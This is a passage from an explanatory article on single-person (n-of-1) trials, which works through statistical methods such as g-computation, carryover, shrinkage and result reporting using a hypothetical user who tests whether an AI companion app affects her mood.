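6. To get an interval, she uses the fitted equations to generate several hundred artificial data sets in the order of conditions she actually followed. She refits the equations to each one and repeats the calculation. The spread of the answers shows how uncertain her estimate is.

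The equations in this small example are invented and leave out random variation. "App" is 1 on days with the app and 0 on days without it.

people talked to = 3 − 1 × app

mood = 3 + 0.5 × app + 0.4 × people talked to + 0.3 × last night's mood

If Joan's mood is 6 the night before, the two simulations go as follows:

| Night | App every day | App never | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.10 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
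| 2 | 6.13 | 6.00 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 6.14 | 6.00 | 0.14 |

After that the difference stays at 0.14. The conversations raise her mood by 0.5 points a night, but she talks to one person fewer, which lowers it by 0.4. The net benefit of 0.1 builds up to 0.14 because each night's mood affects the next.

### Why adjusting for social contact needs care

An ordinary regression that includes the number of people Joan talked to would overstate the effect of the app. In this example it would give 0.5, more than three times the true effect of steady use. Many analysts would include that number because it clearly affects mood. But the regression then compares days with and without the app on which she talked to equally many people, so it leaves out the harm the app does by reducing contact, which may be the harm she is most worried about.

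The 0.5 might not even be a reliable estimate of what the conversations do by themselves. If the app usually keeps Joan at home, a day with both the app and plenty of company probably had something unusual about it, such as a friend's birthday, which would also improve her mood. Unless she recorded the birthday, the regression could attribute that improvement to the app.

G-computation avoids the first problem because it models social contact with a separate equation that includes the app as a cause. It can't avoid the second if contact and mood share unrecorded causes whose effects last into later days. When Joan compares whole weeks, her simplest safe choice is not to adjust for social contact. She can adjust for public holidays or the weather, because the app can't change them.

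For g-computation, Joan must also have at least two days in a row in each condition if yesterday's condition directly affects today's mood, and longer runs if the direct effect lasts longer. Indirect effects can last indefinitely if they pass through variables she has recorded. The equations must also stay the same throughout the trial, an assumption called *stationarity*, which an update to the chatbot could break.

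Piccininni and colleagues tried both kinds of analysis on two people who tested an acne gel for 16 days, with two days on and two days off. Five raters scored shuffled photographs of their skin from 0 (no visible acne) to 1. Simple subtraction gave an increase of 0.081 with the gel for the first person (95% interval −0.013 to 0.175) and a reduction of 0.094 for the second (0.040 to 0.148). G-computation, which allowed for temperature, time of day and effects of earlier measurements, gave increases of 0.067 to 0.115 for the first person and reductions of 0.069 to 0.103 for the second, depending on the day and time. The two analyses led to similar conclusions, though both could be wrong if something unrecorded changed with the schedule.

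### A different estimand

Daza defines the individual effect differently, as the *average period treatment effect*. This is the difference the current period's condition makes, averaged over the periods of the trial and over the conditions that could have come before. It matches Piccininni and colleagues' estimand if there is no carryover, but otherwise the two can differ greatly.

In the earlier withdrawal example, Joan's mood averaged 5.4 in her first week without the app and 6.0 at all other times. If she tossed a coin for each week, half of her weeks off would follow a week with the app and average 5.4, and the other half would average 6.0. Her weeks off would therefore average 5.7, and Daza's effect would be 0.3 in the app's favour. Under Piccininni and colleagues' definition, the effect would be 0.6 in the first week and zero from the second week onward.

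All of these numbers are correct. Daza's effect would help someone who expects to keep switching, such as a person who uses a companion only in some weeks. Joan wants to know whether to delete her companion for good, so comparing always using it with never using it is closer to her question.

### What randomising the order guarantees

In a large group trial, randomisation tends to make the two groups alike. Joan is the same person in both conditions, so her genes, upbringing and job can't explain a difference between them. But her weeks can differ, and four coin tosses may not balance the good and bad weeks between conditions. A bad week that lowers that week's average by 1 point shifts her estimate by 0.25, upward if it falls in a week without the app and downward if it falls in a week with it. These errors would cancel over many repetitions of the trial, but they may not cancel in the one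 trial Joan runs.

Piccininni and colleagues' methods don't require a random order. The acne trials followed a fixed schedule, and the analysis assumed that the processes behind the ratings stayed the same. A random order is valuable when that assumption is doubtful. With a suitable randomised design and no carryover, the simple difference is an unbiased estimate of the average effect over the days of the trial, even if mood drifts or the app's effect changes. Randomisation also justifies the randomisation test and stops Joan from choosing the easy weeks for the app.

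Randomisation can't stop Sunday's conversation from affecting Tuesday's mood, or stop Joan from knowing which condition she is in. Piccininni and colleagues, however, cite work that describes it as a way to eliminate confounding from autocorrelation and carryover.

### A month without alcohol

The closest published example of this kind of analysis is *Individual-centric N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Wiehn and Konigorski, 2026), which studied a healthy man in his early thirties in Berlin who had decided to give up drinking for January 2024 as part of a national campaign. His month without alcohol resembles giving up an AI companion because he knew which condition he was in, drinking was part of his social life, and its effects could last beyond the evening.

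He recorded his mood from −2 to 2 every eight hours from early December to early March, along with his drinks and whether he had met anyone socially. That gave 264 ratings, 93 of them from the dry month, with none missing. The spreadsheet hid his earlier entries so that they wouldn't influence new ones. He made only about half the entries within ten minutes of the scheduled time, and he relied on memory for the late ones.

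His average mood was 0.54 in the dry month and 0.47 outside it. But the dry month had fewer days off work and less company, and both were associated with better mood. The researchers fitted separate models for social contact, drinking and mood, then simulated his three months 800 times with constant abstinence and 800 times with his usual drinking. In the simulations, abstinence raised his mood by an average of 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.15. On Joan's scale of 0 to 10, that would be about 0.1, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.4.

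Drinking may also have had a delayed effect on his mood. In the models, drinks had no clear relationship with mood over the same eight hours, but each extra drink lowered the odds of a better mood rating at the next time point by about 15% (coefficient −0.16, 95% interval −0.29 to −0.02). In the simulations, abstinence improved his morning mood by 0.13 points (the interval included zero) and made almost no difference at midnight. Joan's single rating at nine in the evening could miss a similar delayed effect. If she sometimes chats late into the night and sleeps badly, a second rating in the morning would be more likely to detect the effect.

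The interval looks narrow for one person, but it depends heavily on the models. The man had only one period of abstinence, with ordinary drinking before and after, so he didn't switch repeatedly between the two. If January was gloomier than December for reasons he didn't record, the 93 ratings from January can't separate that from the effect of abstinence. He was also ill for three days that month. The interval comes from data sets simulated with the fitted models, so it accounts for chance variation within those models but not for an unusual month.

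The researchers also assumed that abstinence could affect his mood only through the number of drinks. This excludes any effect of pride in keeping to the challenge or resentment at missing a party. In Joan's trial, the same assumption would mean that only her minutes of chatting matter, which would rule out expectancy effects and anticipation by definition.

Another weak point is how the model treats social contact. The man reported being in company at 27.5% of time points outside the dry month and 15.1% during it. In the model, contact depended on the time of day, days off, and his previous mood and drinks, but not directly on the decision to abstain. If he stayed at home to avoid temptation, the model would leave out part of the downside of abstaining. For a companion app, a direct effect of abstaining on social contact is too plausible to leave out, since Zhao and colleagues found that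 people who gave up AI for two weeks saw others in person more often.

His data also lacked some combinations. Outside the dry month, for example, he never drank between midnight and four in the afternoon unless he had been with people. A model can still make predictions for these situations, but they come from its equations rather than his experience. Joan would have the same problem if she never saw friends on evenings with the app.

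### Borrowing from other people's trials

If other companion users complete the same trial, their results can improve Joan's estimate. *From concepts, theory, and evidence of heterogeneity of treatment effects* describes the usual method, shrinkage, as a weighted average of the person's effect and the group's, with more weight on the more precise of the two.

Suppose Joan completes six pairs and her estimate is 1.0 points, with a standard error of 0.42. Across the series, the average effect is 0.1, and people's true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3. The weight on her own estimate is

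0.3² / (0.3² + 0.42²) = 0.34

and her new estimate is

0.34 × 1.0 + 0.66 × 0.1 ≈ 0.40

The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.42 × √0.34, or 0.24, so the 95% interval is about −0.07 to 0.88. From this person's data alone, and treating the standard error as known, the interval would be 0.18 to 1.82.

The reduction may seem harsh, but if effects follow a bell curve with these values, only about one person in 740 gains a full point or more. Someone who records 1.0 in a noisy trial is much more likely to have a moderate benefit and some good luck. With more data of her own, Joan would need to borrow less:

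| Pairs completed | Weight on her own result | Estimate after shrinkage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.25 to 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.40 | −0.07 to 0.88 |
| 24 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.36 to 1.04 |

A series also helps to measure the noise. Senn's example has 12 simulated asthma patients, each with at most three pairs, which is far too few to estimate each patient's variability separately. He therefore assumes that all the patients have the same variability and estimates it from their pooled data. The patients' average benefits range from 50 to 348 millilitres of air breathed out in a second, but this spread is no wider than the noise would produce if they all benefited equally.

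Shrinkage can mislead when the group is small or Joan is unlike the rest of it. Konigorski and colleagues advise great care with fewer than ten trials and suggest avoiding this kind of model with fewer than five, because so few trials can't show how much people differ. Their warning comes from research on combining ordinary group trials, and nobody has established whether the same limits apply to n-of-1 trials. The usual assumption that people's responses follow a bell curve also works badly if most people barely respond and a few respond strongly. If the app harms one user by 2 points, the model would pull her estimate towards no harm. Models that allow for extreme responders reduce this problem, and researchers should also show each person's unpooled result.

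Pooling can't remove a bias that all participants share. Suppose knowing the condition adds 0.30 points to everyone's difference. Joan's own estimate and the group's average both contain the extra 0.30, so any weighted average of the two does too. Without the bias, her 0.40 would be 0.10, and the group's average would be −0.20 instead of 0.10, which means that the app slightly lowers the average user's mood. With 1,000 participants, the estimated average would still be 0.10, with a margin of about 0.03, so the series would seem to show clearly that the app raises the average user's mood when it actually lowers it.

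A bias that varies between people instead makes a series of trials exaggerate how much the app's true effects vary. If some participants expect the app to help and others are embarrassed by using it, their ratings will differ even if the app affects them all equally. Carryover is easier to handle because, as Konigorski and colleagues note, a series contains many more switches than one trial, so researchers can use it to estimate the average carryover. They still have to choose a model of how carryover fades.

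### How participants read their results

Even a correct analysis may not change what people do. In *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Influence of mHealth-Supported N-of-1 Trials*, the study of 30-day self-experiments described earlier, 447 people enrolled and 259 completed the final survey. Each received a graph and a written summary of how they fared with and without their chosen activity. The researchers then measured enthusiasm by asking how helpful the activity had been and how likely people were to continue it.

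People's earlier confidence in the activity and their interpretation of the results together explained 33% of the variation in enthusiasm, compared with only 14% for earlier confidence and the actual results. Once the researchers accounted for interpretation, the actual results no longer made a significant difference to enthusiasm. Confident participants were also more likely to interpret their results as showing at least some benefit (68%, against 53% of the others).

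This doesn't prove that people ignored their data. The questions about how helpful the activity had been and what the results meant were very similar, so the answers were bound to agree somewhat. The researchers also asked about earlier confidence only after the trial, when people may have adjusted their memories to fit the outcome. And a difference based on 15 days in each condition can be mostly noise, so a participant with good reasons for an earlier opinion might be right to keep it. People who were less confident to begin with were more influenced by how they read their results.

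According to *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials*, up to 40% of patients with chronic pain may change their preferred treatment after a trial, but not necessarily to the one their own results favoured. Trying each treatment and keeping records may matter more to them than the statistical comparison. *Randomized Personalized Trial for Stress Management Compared to Standard of Care* (2026) still lists how people use their results as a question for future research.

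### Returning the result

Many people find uncertainty hard to interpret. In *Patient Perceptions of Their Own Data in mHealth Technology–Enabled N-of-1 Trials*, some patients found the summaries of their data confusing and almost all wanted simple presentations, although more than half had a background in mathematics, science, engineering or health care. Schmid and Yang (2022), in *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, find that most people are comfortable with averages but don't realise that averages without a measure of uncertainty lead to poor decisions. They describe a heart rhythm study that gave each participant the probability that a suspected trigger made episodes more likely, along with a calendar showing their episodes and the days they were exposed to the trigger.

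A calendar would suit Joan too, because she could see how much her weeks varied before reading any statistics. After shrinkage, her estimate of 0.40 implies a 95% chance that the app improves her mood at least slightly, but only a 35% chance of an improvement of half a point or more. If she heard only the first figure, she might think the app helped her a lot.

Konigorski and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which differences are too small to matter. In a series of diet trials for children with bowel disease, the researchers treated a change of less than 20% in the number of bowel movements as unimportant. They then reported each child's probability of a meaningful benefit, a meaningful harm and no meaningful difference. Joan might decide that differences of less than half a point don't matter. She should also decide how sure she needs to be, since Schmid and Yang note that some people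 act on any probability above 50% while others want a much higher one.

*Personalized Feedback for Personalized Trials* recommends a plain-language summary that covers what the study tested, what happened, any ill effects and how the result could help. The central paragraph should also state how far the participant can trust the number. Suppose a trial of a warm and a neutral chatbot produced a clear result. The summary could read:

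> Your mood was about 1.8 points higher in weeks with the warm version. Allowing for chance, the difference is probably between 0.9 and 2.7 points. Even 0.9 is more than the half point you said would matter to you. You guessed the version correctly in 7 of 12 weeks, which is close to what random guessing would give, so your beliefs about the version probably don't explain most of the difference.

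Joan's eight-week result is unclear, and the wording should make it hard to mistake for a finding of no effect:

> Your mood was 0.4 points higher on average in weeks with the app, but your mood varied a lot from week to week. The app could be lowering your mood by about a third of a point, raising it by more than a point or doing almost nothing, and we can't tell which from this trial. If you have other reasons to keep or delete the app, it is reasonable to go by those.

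The hardest result to explain is one that is statistically clear but probably biased. Suppose a longer trial of the app gave a difference of 0.9 points, and Joan had predicted 1 point beforehand:

> Your ratings were clearly higher in weeks with the app, by about 0.9 points (probably between 0.5 and 1.3). But you knew when you had the app, and you expected a difference of about this size. Your mood was also lowest in the first two days of each week off, when you may have been missing it. Some or all of the difference could have come from your expectations or from missing the app, and repeating the same trial wouldn't show whether it did. A break of several weeks would show whether the low mood passes.

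Joan can keep rating her mood after she decides. Piccininni and colleagues suggest checking a trial's predictions against ratings collected afterwards. Based on her weeks off the app, Joan's mood should average about 5.9 if she deletes it. If it averaged 6.5 in the second and third months, she would have reason to doubt that those weeks were representative of life without the app, though a new job or better weather might also explain the improvement.
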